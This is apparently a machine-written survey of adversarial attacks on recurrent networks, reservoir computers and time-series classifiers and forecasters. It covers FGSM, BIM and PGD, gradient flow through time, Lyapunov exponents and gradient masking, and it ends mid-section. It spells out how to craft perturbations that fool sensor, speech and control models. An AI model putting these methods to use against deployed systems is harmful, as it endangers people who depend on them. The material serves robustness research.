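# Adversarial robustness of recurrent neural networks and time-series models

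## Recurrent networks, time-series models and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input, chosen to make its output as wrong as possible or to move it to a value an attacker wants. Researchers first studied such changes in image recognition. The same problem arises for models that process sequences, such as heart recordings, electricity demand, river levels or traffic speeds. Many of these models carry a summary of the past from one time step to the next, so a change at one step can still affect the output many steps later.

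### Recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence step by step and stores what it has read so far in a vector of numbers, the hidden state. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe the plain version. At step $t$ the network combines the new input $x_t$ with the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$:

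$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + W_{in} x_t + b), \qquad y_t = W_{out} h_t + b_y$$

Training sets the weight matrices $W$, $W_{in}$ and $W_{out}$ and the constant offsets $b$ and $b_y$. The function tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The network uses the same matrices at every step, so it can process sequences of any length.

An early input affects a late output only through repeated multiplication by $W$ and repeated squashing. Training sends derivatives back along the same path, where they tend to vanish or explode. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) reduces this problem with a separate memory cell and gates, which are small learned functions with values between 0 and 1. The gates control how much of the old cell content to keep, how much new content to add, and how much of the cell appears in the hidden state. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) works similarly, with two gates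 and no separate cell. State-space models are a newer family that also passes a state from step to step. In the versions common in deep learning, the state update is linear and the nonlinear layers sit outside it, which makes long sequences efficient to process. Some of them, such as Mamba, also let the current input set the coefficients of the update, so the coefficients act partly as gates.

### Reservoir computers and the echo state property

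A reservoir computer is a recurrent network in which the internal weights are random and stay fixed, and training touches only the output layer, the readout. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks*, trace the idea to two independent proposals: Herbert Jaeger's echo state network of 2001, now the standard software form, and the liquid state machine that Wolfgang Maass and co-workers built from spiking neurons in 2002. Zhang and Vargas (2023), in *A Survey on Reservoir Computing and Its Interdisciplinary Applications*, give the usual "leaky" update. With $r_t$ for the reservoir's hidden state, it reads

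$$r_t = (1-\alpha)\, r_{t-1} + \alpha \tanh(W r_{t-1} + W_{in} x_t), \qquad y_t = W_{out} r_t$$

The leaking rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of the reservoir. At $\alpha = 1$ the old state enters only through $W$, as in the plain RNN. At small $\alpha$ most of the old state carries over unchanged. To train the readout, one runs the reservoir on the training inputs, collects the states, and picks the $W_{out}$ that minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights:

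$$\sum_t \| y^{*}_t - W_{out} r_t \|^2 + \beta \| W_{out} \|^2$$

where $y^{*}_t$ is the desired output. This is ridge regression, and it has an exact solution, so no gradient ever has to travel back through time.

The scheme works only if the reservoir's present state depends on its input history alone and not on the state in which it happened to start. This is the echo state property. One can see when it holds by running two copies of the same reservoir on the same input from different starting states $r$ and $r'$. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so after one step the distance between the copies is at most

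$$(1 - \alpha + \alpha\, \sigma_{max})\, \| r - r' \|$$

where $\sigma_{max}$ is the largest singular value of $W$, the most by which $W$ can stretch any vector. If $\sigma_{max}$ is below 1, the whole factor is below 1 and the gap shrinks geometrically, whatever the input. For a tanh reservoir this condition is therefore sufficient. It is also strict. Yildiz, Jaeger and Kiebel (2012), in *Re-Visiting the Echo State Property*, note that practitioners seldom use it, because such a reservoir loses its input very quickly.

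What practitioners do instead is scale $W$ until its spectral radius, the largest absolute eigenvalue, falls below 1. This is a rule of thumb and not a guarantee. Yildiz and colleagues give a counterexample with only two neurons:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 10 \\ -0.012 & 1.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The spectral radius of $W$ is 0.977, but with zero input the reservoir has three stable resting points, one at the origin and two near $(0.999, 0.438)$ and $(-0.999, -0.438)$. The starting state determines which one it reaches. The eigenvalues describe the long-run effect of multiplying by $W$ repeatedly without applying the tanh. They don't limit how far a single multiplication can stretch a vector, which here is by a factor of just over 10, and applying the tanh between multiplications keeps some starting states from decaying to zero.

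The rule also fails for spectral radii above 1, where a reservoir can still have the echo state property. A one-neuron reservoir with the update $\tanh(2r + 1)$ has a spectral radius of 2, yet it settles near 0.995 from every starting state because the constant input pushes the neuron onto the flat part of the tanh curve. With zero input, a spectral radius above 1 destroys the property. Whether a reservoir has the property therefore depends on both its input and its weights.

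The rule has survived mostly because large random matrices behave better than the counterexample. *Nonlinear system modeling with random matrices* (2012) showed that the update of a random reservoir contracts with high probability even when only the weaker spectral-radius condition holds. If $W$ is symmetric, as in *Error Bounds and Periodic-Point Approximation in Autonomous Echo State Networks* (Abbajee, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), the spectral radius equals the largest singular value, so the rule is a guarantee. Some papers, including *Reviving the Dynamics of Attacked Reservoir Computers* (Cao, Guan and colleagues, 2023), still state it as a guarantee for any $W$.

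The echo state property guarantees that the gap between the perturbed and clean runs closes after the perturbation stops, because both runs then receive the same input and differ only in their states. The property alone does not limit how large the gap can get while the perturbation lasts.

### Classification, forecasting and closed loops

A classifier assigns a whole sequence to one of a few categories, such as "normal heartbeat" or "arrhythmia", so an attack succeeds if it changes the label. A forecaster predicts future values of the series. Since a forecast is almost never exactly right even without an attack, the natural measure of success is how much the attack increases the error, or how close it brings the forecast to the attacker's target value.

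Forecasters also differ in how they look ahead. In one-step forecasting the model receives each true observation and predicts the next. In closed-loop forecasting its own prediction becomes its next input, over and over. For a reservoir without leak, substituting the readout for the input gives a system that runs with no outside input at all:

$$r_{t+1} = \tanh(W r_t + W_{in} W_{out} r_t + b)$$

When a model takes its own predictions as input, its errors compound. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and one step of the true system stretches the distance between two states by a factor of at most $c$. Abbajee and colleagues prove that, as long as the true and predicted paths stay in the region where these limits hold, the error after $n$ steps is at most $\varepsilon (1 + c + c^2 + \dots + c^{n-1})$. With $c = 2$ and ten steps, that is $1023\,\varepsilon$. This is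 a worst-case bound. In their tests, a bound based on the stretching along the actual path stayed informative for 1.8 to 3.3 times as many steps. An attacker who controls only the observations has to act before the model starts running on its own predictions, but the later steps may amplify the resulting error.

### What the attacker may do, know and want

Every claim about robustness depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can change, what they know, and what they want.

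The budget, $\varepsilon$, limits the size of the change, as measured by a norm. The most common choice is the $L_\infty$ norm, the largest change at any single time step. The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and some attacks on sequences count how many steps they alter. Budgets under different norms are hard to compare. For example, a change of 0.1 at each of 400 time steps has an $L_\infty$ size of 0.1 and an $L_2$ size of 2. The meaning of a budget also depends on the units of the series. If the series is rescaled to unit variance, a budget of 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation, which may be invisible for one sensor and obvious for another.

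A perturbation small enough to be harmless as random noise can cause severe errors when an attacker chooses its direction. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared adversarial perturbations with random noise on handwritten digits. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half of them were still classified correctly.

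Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation of adversarial examples that needs only a linear model. Shifting each of the $n$ inputs to a weighted sum by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. Each input changes by only $\varepsilon$, but the total effect grows in proportion to $n$, whereas random shifts mostly cancel. The effect can therefore be large for a long multivariate series, which has many inputs.

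The 2025 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. The gradient attacks below need only access to the model and its weights. A black-box attacker sees little more than the model's outputs, but can train a substitute model and attack that instead. The resulting perturbations often work on the original model too. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. White-box access is a strong assumption, which NIST justifies as a way to test a system against the worst case.

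An attack can be untargeted, aiming for any wrong answer, or targeted, aiming for a particular one. In forecasting, unlike in classification, the attacker usually has no correct answer to push the model away from, because the true future values are not available, as *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), a study of energy forecasting, points out. The attacker can use the model's own clean forecast instead, but under squared error the gradient at the clean input is then exactly zero, so the attacker has to start from a slightly displaced point or pick a target value.

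### FGSM, BIM and PGD

Let $\mathcal{L}(x, y)$ be the model's loss on input $x$ with correct answer $y$. An untargeted attacker seeks the perturbation within the budget that maximizes this loss. A gradient attack searches for it using the derivative of the loss with respect to the input. Training uses nearly the same computation but differentiates with respect to the weights.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step:

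$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y))$$

FGSM moves each input value by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss. This would be the best possible attack under an $L_\infty$ budget if the loss were linear in the input, and it is also exact for logistic regression. On a model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

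Deep and recurrent networks are not linear, and the gradient at the starting point can mislead over a long step. The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, takes many small steps of size $\eta$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left( x^{k} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{k}, y)) \right), \qquad x^0 = x$$

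The clip operation moves any value more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to that limit. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the desired output and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) generalises the basic iterative method (BIM) by replacing the clip with a projection onto whatever set of perturbations the threat model allows. The search usually starts from a random point in that set and is often repeated from several such points. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) documents a widely used software library that implements BIM as PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget and no random start.

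To test how close PGD comes to the true worst case, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. PGD is therefore a hard test, but passing it does not prove that a model is safe. The three methods are still the standard baselines for time series, according to *GENADA* (2026).

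### Graph inputs and two kinds of "structural attack"

Some forecasting models take a graph as input. In a traffic model, for example, each road sensor is a node, its recent speed readings are the node's features, and links join connected sensors, often with a weight for distance. The model forecasts each node's values from the features of that node and its neighbours. An attacker can therefore alter the features, as in the attacks described so far, or the links.

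The phrase "structural attack" has two meanings, and results about one reveal little about the other. In work on graph models, it means adding or deleting links in the input graph while leaving the trained model intact. "Graph rewiring attack" is a clearer name for this. Cao and colleagues use "attack" for the removal of nodes or connections inside a reservoir computer whose input is unaltered. They note that "attacked" could equally be read as "failed", since a worn-out component in a hardware reservoir has the same effect. "Network damage" is a better term for this second meaning. In the terms of NIST's taxonomy, an attacker needs control of the test data to rewire the graph and control of the model to damage the network deliberately.

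### From images to sequences

The attack that Szegedy and colleagues described in 2013 was slow because it used an optimiser to search for the smallest $L_2$ change that would make a network give an image a chosen label. They also found that many of the resulting images fooled other networks, even ones with different training data, which makes substitute-model attacks possible. A year later, FGSM reduced the work to one gradient computation, and Goodfellow and colleagues already listed the LSTM among the designs they thought too linear to resist it. Papernot and colleagues extended FGSM to recurrent networks in 2016, noting that it applies unchanged whenever the loss is differentiable and the inputs are continuous. Measured time series meet the second condition more easily than text does. Later work, which *INTARG* (2026) surveys, attacked time-series classifiers, adapted FGSM and BIM to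 forecasters, and then pursued goals specific to forecasting, such as pushing a prediction steadily too high or too low.

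## How a small input change travels through a recurrent network

To run FGSM or PGD on a recurrent network, an attacker needs the derivative of the loss with respect to every input in the sequence, including inputs processed long before the output. The formula for that derivative also gives a first estimate of how much damage a small change can do, because the change travels through the same chain of updates.

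### The gradient with respect to an early input

A plain RNN updates its hidden state by $h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + W_{in} x_t + b)$. Suppose the loss $\mathcal{L}$ depends only on the output after the last step, $T$. Because the network applies the same update at every step, it can be "unrolled" into a deep feed-forward network with one layer per step and the same weights in every layer. The unrolled network has no loops, so the ordinary chain rule applies.

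A small change in one hidden state changes the next one through the Jacobian

$$J_s = \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial h_{s-1}} = D_s W, \qquad D_s = \mathrm{diag}(1 - h_s^2)$$

where $D_s$ holds the slope of tanh at each unit. A change in the input $x_t$ enters the hidden state through $D_t W_{in}$ and then passes through every later Jacobian:

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_t} = J_T \, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1} \, D_t W_{in}$$

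Multiplying by the derivative of the loss with respect to the final state gives the gradient that the attacker wants:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \mathcal{L} = W_{in}^\top D_t \, J_{t+1}^\top \cdots J_T^\top \, \nabla_{h_T} \mathcal{L}$$

The attacker computes the input gradients with backpropagation through time, the procedure that also trains these networks, instead of forming the long matrix product explicitly. The attacker runs the network forward and stores the hidden states, then starts from $\nabla_{h_T} \mathcal{L}$ and multiplies it by one transposed Jacobian at a time, moving backwards. At each step, multiplying the current vector by $D_t$ and then $W_{in}^\top$ gives the gradient for that step's input. One forward and one backward pass yield the gradients for all $T$ inputs. If the loss also depends on earlier outputs, the attacker adds their gradients at the corresponding steps of the backward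 pass.

To first order, the best attack under an $L_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of all these gradients. How much early inputs contribute to that sum depends on the product of Jacobians. This product stretches no vector by more than a factor of $\sigma_{max}^{\,T-t}$, where $\sigma_{max}$ is the largest singular value of $W$. The same bound gave the strict condition for the echo state property. If $\sigma_{max}$ is below 1, the influence of an input fades geometrically. If it is above 1, the influence may grow, hold steady or still fade, depending on how many units are on the flat part of the tanh curve.

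### A one-unit example

A single linear unit makes the three cases concrete. Let $h_t = w h_{t-1} + u x_t$ with $u = 0.5$, and let the attacker change each of 50 inputs by at most $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The change in the final state is

$$\Delta h_{50} = \sum_{t=1}^{50} u\, w^{50-t}\, \delta_t$$

For positive $w$, the worst case is to shift every input in the same direction, which gives $\varepsilon u (1 + w + \dots + w^{49})$. If the shifts have random signs instead, their effects partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the result is $\varepsilon u \sqrt{1 + w^2 + \dots + w^{98}}$.

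| $w$ | Worst-case change | Standard deviation, random signs | Share of the worst case from the first 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.050 | 0.011 | 1% |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.035 | 20% |
| 1.1 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 62% |

At $w = 0.9$ the effect of earlier inputs fades, so a longer sequence would hardly help the attacker. At $w = 1$ the unit sums its inputs, so the worst case grows in proportion to the length. At $w = 1.1$ the earliest inputs matter most. The attacker's advantage over random noise is about fourfold at $w = 0.9$ and $w = 1.1$. It is about sevenfold at $w = 1$, where all 50 inputs count equally and the attacker gains the most from making every change push the output in the same direction.

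The figure of 5.8 is a linear estimate, and a tanh unit can't leave the range from −1 to 1. With the same weights and a clean input of zero, the attack drives a tanh unit to about 0.52 after 50 steps. The curve is flatter there, so each further step multiplies a small disturbance by 0.8. This saturation limits the damage, but a change of 0.01 per step has still moved the unit from zero to near the largest value it can hold without input. Most random sign patterns would also push the unit well away from zero, so at $w = 1.1$ the attacker doesn't need to choose the signs carefully.

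### Lyapunov exponents

For a full network, the number that plays the role of $w$ is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent. Over the $k = T - t$ steps between an input and the answer, it is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{k} \ln \sigma_1\!\left( J_T \cdots J_{t+1} \right)$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of the product. The most sensitive direction grows by a factor $e^{\lambda k}$. In the linear example $\lambda$ is simply $\ln w$, which is −0.105 for $w = 0.9$ and 0.095 for $w = 1.1$.

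As $k$ grows, the exponent settles to a long-run value. Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* that if the inputs come from a stationary random source, all typical input sequences share the same exponents, although the hidden states follow different paths. If the largest exponent is negative, small perturbations die out; if it is near zero, some persist for many steps; and if it is positive, the network is chaotic. The values depend on the inputs as well as the weights. An attacker's changes don't come from the usual random source, and real sequences are finite, so for an attack the exponent along the particular sequence matters more than the long-run average.

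Multiplying hundreds of Jacobians together and then taking singular values fails numerically. The standard method, which Vogt and colleagues adapted to modern RNN software, follows a set of perpendicular unit vectors. At each step it applies the Jacobian, makes the vectors perpendicular again with a QR decomposition, and records how much each one stretched. Averaging the logarithms of each vector's stretch factors over all steps gives the Lyapunov exponents. For LSTMs that predicted the characters of *War and Peace* or motion-capture signals, computing the exponents took about 4% of the total training time. Vogt and colleagues wanted to predict which networks would train well and ran no attacks, but the same calculation could be used to look for fragile inputs.

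In large random networks, the point where perturbations start to grow depends on how the weights are distributed. With Gaussian weights and no input, a tanh network of $N$ units becomes unstable around zero when the variance of the weights exceeds $1/N$. Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz (2025), in *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied heavy-tailed weights, where a few connections are very strong. With these weights, the threshold falls slowly as the network gets larger, and the largest exponent stays close to zero over a wider range of weight scales than with Gaussian weights. An exponent near zero gives the network long memory, as in the row for $w = 1$.

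### What gates change

An LSTM updates its memory cell $c_t$ by

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

where $f_t$ is the forget gate, $i_t$ the input gate, $g_t$ the new content, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If the gates stayed fixed, the derivative of the final cell with respect to an earlier one would be the product of the forget gates in between, with no weight matrix and no tanh slope. A gate at 0.9 leaves 0.5% of a change after 50 steps, and a gate at 0.99 leaves 61%. Since a gate never exceeds 1, this direct path cannot amplify a perturbation. It can preserve one, though. Training an LSTM to remember pushes the gates towards 1, and the cell then adds up small adversarial changes as faithfully as it adds up the signal. The GRU has a similar direct path, along which one of its gates sets how much of the old hidden state carries over.

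However, the gates change with the current input and the previous hidden state, which adds terms to the Jacobian. If a cell holds the value 5, lowering its forget gate by 0.1 removes 0.5 in a single step. These indirect paths run through weight matrices and can amplify the input change. They also let the attacker make the network lose what it has stored. *SpectralGuard* (2026) describes such an attack on state-space models whose coefficients depend on the input. The attack uses PGD to find input tokens that lower the spectral radius of the state update, so that the memory collapses while the output still looks plausible.

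### The first attacks on recurrent networks

In 2016 it wasn't obvious that gradient attacks would work on recurrent networks. An earlier attack based on the network's Jacobian assumed a computation without loops, and the paper that introduced it left recurrent networks for future work. Papernot and colleagues solved this by unrolling the network over its time steps, then computing the derivative of every output step with respect to every input step. They tested this method in two experiments.

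The first used an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The model turned each word into 128 numbers, and the attack computed which way each number should move to make the current answer less likely. Words are discrete, so the attacker can't add a small amount to those numbers. Instead, the algorithm searched a dictionary of 10,000 words for the one whose difference from the original best matched those directions, swapped it in, and repeated this with other words until the answer flipped. It fooled the model on all 2,000 reviews, changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. In one negative review, replacing the opening "I" with "Excellent" was enough.

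The 100% figure applies only to the training reviews, which the model had classified perfectly before the attack. Its accuracy on new reviews was only 78.21%. The attack also replaced an eighth of the words, often ungrammatically, which is not a small perturbation in the sense that matters for sensor data. The model was easier to attack because it averaged the LSTM's output over all words before classifying. This gave every word a short path to the answer, so the gradient did not have to pass through 70 Jacobians.

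The second experiment is closer to forecasting. A plain RNN learned to map synthetic input sequences to output sequences, each ten steps long, with five values per input step and three per output step. Each output depended strongly on the input one or two steps earlier. To change only the chosen outputs, the attacker looked for input values for which the output's derivative was large at the target step and small at other steps. Changing one input value at step 4 and one at step 6 altered the intended outputs at steps 5 and 8. Papernot and colleagues showed this for an example sequence and left measurement for future work. Because the lags were only one or two steps, the experiment gives little evidence about perturbations that must travel across many steps.

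### Perturbing a sequence as it arrives

Backpropagation through time starts from the end of the sequence, so an attacker tampering with a live sensor feed would have to wait for the last reading before computing how to change the first. Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoided this by treating the network as a system to control, with the perturbation as the control input.

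Run the network twice, on the clean and on the perturbed sequence, and let $e$ be the gap between the two hidden states. In a continuous-time approximation the gap obeys

$$\frac{de}{dt} = A\,e + B\,\delta$$

where $A$ describes how the hidden state acts on itself, $B$ how the input acts on the hidden state, and $\delta$ is the perturbation. Both matrices change over time. The attacker picks the perturbation that best widens the gap already present:

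$$\delta = \alpha B^\top e$$

with a small constant $\alpha$. This contributes $2\alpha \| B^\top e \|^2$ to the growth rate of $\|e\|^2$, which is never negative. Because $B$ itself depends on $\delta$, the formula defines $\delta$ only implicitly, and one solves it by repeated substitution. That converges if $\alpha$ is small enough. A faster version lets $\delta$ follow the solution with a short lag, and the fastest uses the ordinary gradient at the current input. Where the aim is a wrong label and not just a gap, the attacker can replace $e$ with the gradient of a score that falls as the network approaches the correct class, and then take signs as in FGSM.

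Each step needs only the current input and the current hidden states, so the attacker can perturb a signal as it comes in. The work per step is constant, so total computation grows linearly with the length of the sequence. A single backward pass is also linear in length, so the method's advantage is that it doesn't need later inputs. PGD repeats the forward and backward computation at every iteration, which increases the computation by a constant factor.

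Lack of access to future inputs did little to weaken a step-by-step attack on a toy task, telling sine waves apart by their period. Deka and colleagues compared the gradient version of the attack with a perturbation that an optimal-control solver computed from the whole sequence. Both fooled the network with over 94% confidence, and they switched direction at nearly the same moments.

The paper also gives sufficient conditions under which the gap must keep growing. They rest on the matrix measure,

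$$\mu(M) = \lim_{\theta \to 0^+} \frac{\| I + \theta M \| - 1}{\theta}$$

which bounds how fast any solution of $de/dt = M e$ can grow. If $\mu(-A) < 0$ throughout, every gap widens even without further tampering, and then a perturbation exists that makes the two runs diverge steadily. For the faster, lagged version there is a second condition: $B^\top e$ must be nonzero for every nonzero gap, so that the input always has some grip on it.

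These conditions are much harder to meet than they look. For a tanh network, with size measured by the largest entry, the first one requires for every unit $i$

$$\cosh^2(a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} |W_{ij}| < W_{ii}$$

where $a_i$ is the total input to the unit. Set the unit's own state to 1 or −1 and the others to 0: for one of the two signs, $|a_i|$ is at least $W_{ii}$. Since $\cosh^2(s)$ is larger than $s$ for every $s$, the inequality fails there. No tanh network can therefore satisfy it at every state between −1 and 1, though a run may satisfy it for a while when its units stay on the steep part of the curve. The second condition needs at least as many inputs as hidden-state variables. All four networks in the experiments have fewer. The one that recognises human activities, for example, has 9 inputs and 50 hidden units.

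The evidence that the attack works is experimental. A plain RNN that read handwritten digits one row of pixels at a time had an accuracy of 96%, which fell to 61% with perturbations of 0.05 per pixel, 30% with 0.1, and 10% with 0.3, the same as guessing. On the activity data, a GRU with 93% accuracy misclassified every attacked recording of sitting and standing and 85 to 89% of recordings of each of the three kinds of walking, but only 21% of those of lying down. Targeted attacks followed the same pattern. They always succeeded in getting standing classified as sitting, but could get hardly any recording classified as lying down. A network's fragility can thus vary greatly between classes, which an average would hide. For film reviews, Deka and colleagues used a language model to propose replacement words that fit the context. They showed two successful examples, and some of the replacements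 still read as nonsense.

### When a gradient attack fails on a fragile model

All of these attacks need a useful gradient. If the gradient is zero, wrong or very noisy, the attack fails and the model looks robust when it isn't, which is called gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine published defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on it. They designed attacks to get around the problem, and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. They list vanishing or exploding gradients as one cause, in computations that feed their own output back in many times. They were describing certain defences, but any recurrent network on a long sequence also fits the description.

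Gong and Poellabauer (2017), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications*, found vanishing gradients in an LSTM that classified raw speech. Each recording had 96,000 samples, and the derivatives for the first 60,000 were close to zero. Their mathematical explanation is faulty because it bounds each Jacobian by the slope of tanh and leaves out the weight matrix, which can more than make up for a small slope, but the measurement doesn't depend on that explanation. To get around the problem, they trained a convolutional network with no recurrent layers on the same task and attacked it with two steps of BIM. They then tested the LSTM on the altered recordings. Its error rate rose from 16% to 48% in telling sad from angry speech, where guessing gives 50%, and from 31% to 62% in recognising which of four speakers was talking. On all three tasks they tried, the LSTM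 did worse than the convolutional network the perturbations were made for.

The LSTM was clearly fragile, but that doesn't show that its gradient was wrong about the early samples. The damage may have come entirely from the last third of each recording, where the gradient had not vanished. A tiny gradient is often accurate, as in the linear example with $w = 0.9$, where an input from 200 steps ago has a tiny gradient because it has almost no effect. Small gradients also don't stop FGSM, which uses only their signs, unless rounding turns them into exact zeros.

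Saturation can make the gradient misleading, because a derivative describes very small changes and an attacker can make larger ones. For example, a unit with the update $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$ and zero input rests at either 0.957 or −0.957, so it can store one bit. Suppose it starts at the upper point and receives 200 zeros, and the attacker may change only the first 50 of them, by at most 0.6 each. Near the resting point, every step multiplies a small disturbance by 0.17. The derivative of the final state with respect to any of the first 50 inputs is therefore below $10^{-100}$, which single-precision arithmetic, the usual choice in deep learning, rounds to zero, so FGSM changes nothing. Yet lowering the first 12 inputs by 0.6 pushes the unit past zero, and it then settles at the lower point and stays there. Lowering inputs by 0.5 would not push it past zero, however many were lowered.

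Saturation at the output causes a more ordinary version of the same problem, because a classifier that is certain of its answer has a nearly flat loss. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) traced zero gradients in trained ballot-mark classifiers to extreme confidence combined with limited numerical precision. An attacker can avoid this problem by using a loss built from the logits, the scores that the network computes before it converts them to probabilities. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) notes that this was enough to defeat defensive distillation, a well-known defence that relied on saturation. Papernot and colleagues had already used logits for their LSTM because the gradients were more stable.

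If the gradient is misleading only very close to the input, a small random step before the gradient step helps, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes, and so do restarts from several random points. Neither would help much against the one-bit unit, because random shifts mostly cancel and the gradient is zero at nearly every starting point. A gradient-free search that includes a constant shift would find the weakness immediately. An attack through a substitute model may also work, as it did for speech.

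Athalye and colleagues list symptoms that should make an evaluator suspicious of an attack. A one-step attack may beat an iterative one, a black-box attack may beat a white-box one, or random sampling may find adversarial inputs that the gradient attack missed. An attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, so if it doesn't, the attack is at fault. *Keep It Real* (2025) applied this last check to defences that compress images. Every model except one failed under a 400-step PGD attack with a large budget. Replacing that model's gradient with random noise made little difference to the attack, which suggests that the gradient was no better than noise. These tests were run on images, but they don't depend on any property of images and are easy to repeat on a recurrent network. Finding rare failures takes more care. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in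 a spiking speech classifier* (2026) found that a search which followed a fixed gradient ranking missed some of them.

### Whether Lyapunov exponents predict vulnerability

Exponents measure how much a network stretches small changes around one run. They are unreliable as a robustness score because they do not account for a second resting point some distance away. The one-bit unit, for example, has an exponent of about −1.8 at rest, which is very stable, but an attacker can still flip it.

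Most of the more careful recent work on this question concerns networks without recurrence over time, where the layers take the place of time steps. Storm and Linander (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, found that ridges of large positive exponents separate the regions of input space that a network assigns to different classes. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, found the same in neural ODEs, networks whose state changes continuously under a learned rule. With constant weights, such a model resembles an RNN. On a two-dimensional toy problem with two interlocking half-moons, the ridge of large exponents nearly coincided with the decision boundary. This makes sense because the network has to push apart points on either side of the boundary.

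Kuehn and Wöhrer then added a penalty on large exponents to the training loss. When the penalty covered the whole run, the exponents fell almost everywhere, but the classification hardly changed, because the output layer compensated by scaling up the smaller differences. Lower exponents in the hidden state therefore added almost no robustness, since the distance from each input to the nearest wrong answer also hardly changed. A penalty on only the first fifth of the run widened the band of low confidence between the classes without reducing accuracy, which they count as a gain in robustness. A wider band makes mistakes near the boundary less confident, but it doesn't by itself move the boundary away from the data.

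Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, proved that the link between exponents and decision boundaries depends on where one measures sensitivity. For two classes with Gaussian distributions of equal spread, an ideal classifier's output probability is most sensitive exactly at the boundary. One step earlier, at the logit, sensitivity peaks at the boundary if the classifier was trained with squared error, but is the same everywhere if it was trained with cross-entropy, the usual choice, even though both classifiers have the same boundary. With three or more classes, the sensitivity of the probabilities can even have a local minimum at the boundary. An exponent computed from hidden states alone, as is usual for RNNs, thus omits how the readout weights the hidden state and how far the input is from a wrong answer, both of which matter to an attacker.

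Evidence from trained recurrent models is less direct. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, attacked the video input of agents that control simulated robots. These agents store their picture of the surroundings in a recurrent hidden state and choose actions from it. On four tasks the attackers varied which frames they perturbed. For the agent called Dreamer, under an attack aimed at its recurrent dynamics, the average score across budgets, on a scale from 0 to 1, was as follows:

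| Frames perturbed | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.585 |
| First half | 0.748 |
| Second half | 0.802 |
| Every 2nd | 0.803 |
| Every 4th | 0.950 |
| Every 6th | 0.963 |
| All, with random noise | 0.911 |

Attacks on the first half generally did more harm than attacks on the second half, for all four agents. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors that stay in the hidden state after the attack stops. That may be part of the reason, but a robot knocked off course early also stays off course in the simulated world and has more time left to lose points. The results for spaced-out attacks are better evidence about memory. With three clean frames between perturbed ones, the damage nearly disappeared, as one would expect if the clean frames correct the hidden state within a few steps. But the attacker could also perturb only a quarter of the frames, and chose each perturbation to do the most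 harm at that frame, without planning for its later effects. A stronger test would measure the finite-time exponents of such a model along each run and check whether they predict which inputs the attack can succeed on.

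## Attacks on models that classify time series

There are two ways to write an attack on a classifier $f$ as a constrained optimisation problem. One looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label of a series $x$:

$$\min_{\delta} \| \delta \| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + \delta) \neq f(x)$$

An attack can search for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's classification of a series, or it can maximise the loss within a fixed perturbation budget, as FGSM, BIM and PGD do approximately. Finding the smallest perturbation for each series is more informative for evaluation because it gives the success rate at every budget, but it takes more computation.

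### How a series differs from an image

A short time series gives an attacker fewer small changes to combine than a photograph does. A photograph has tens of thousands of input values or more, while series in the UCR archive, the standard collection of datasets for time-series classification, can have as few as 24.

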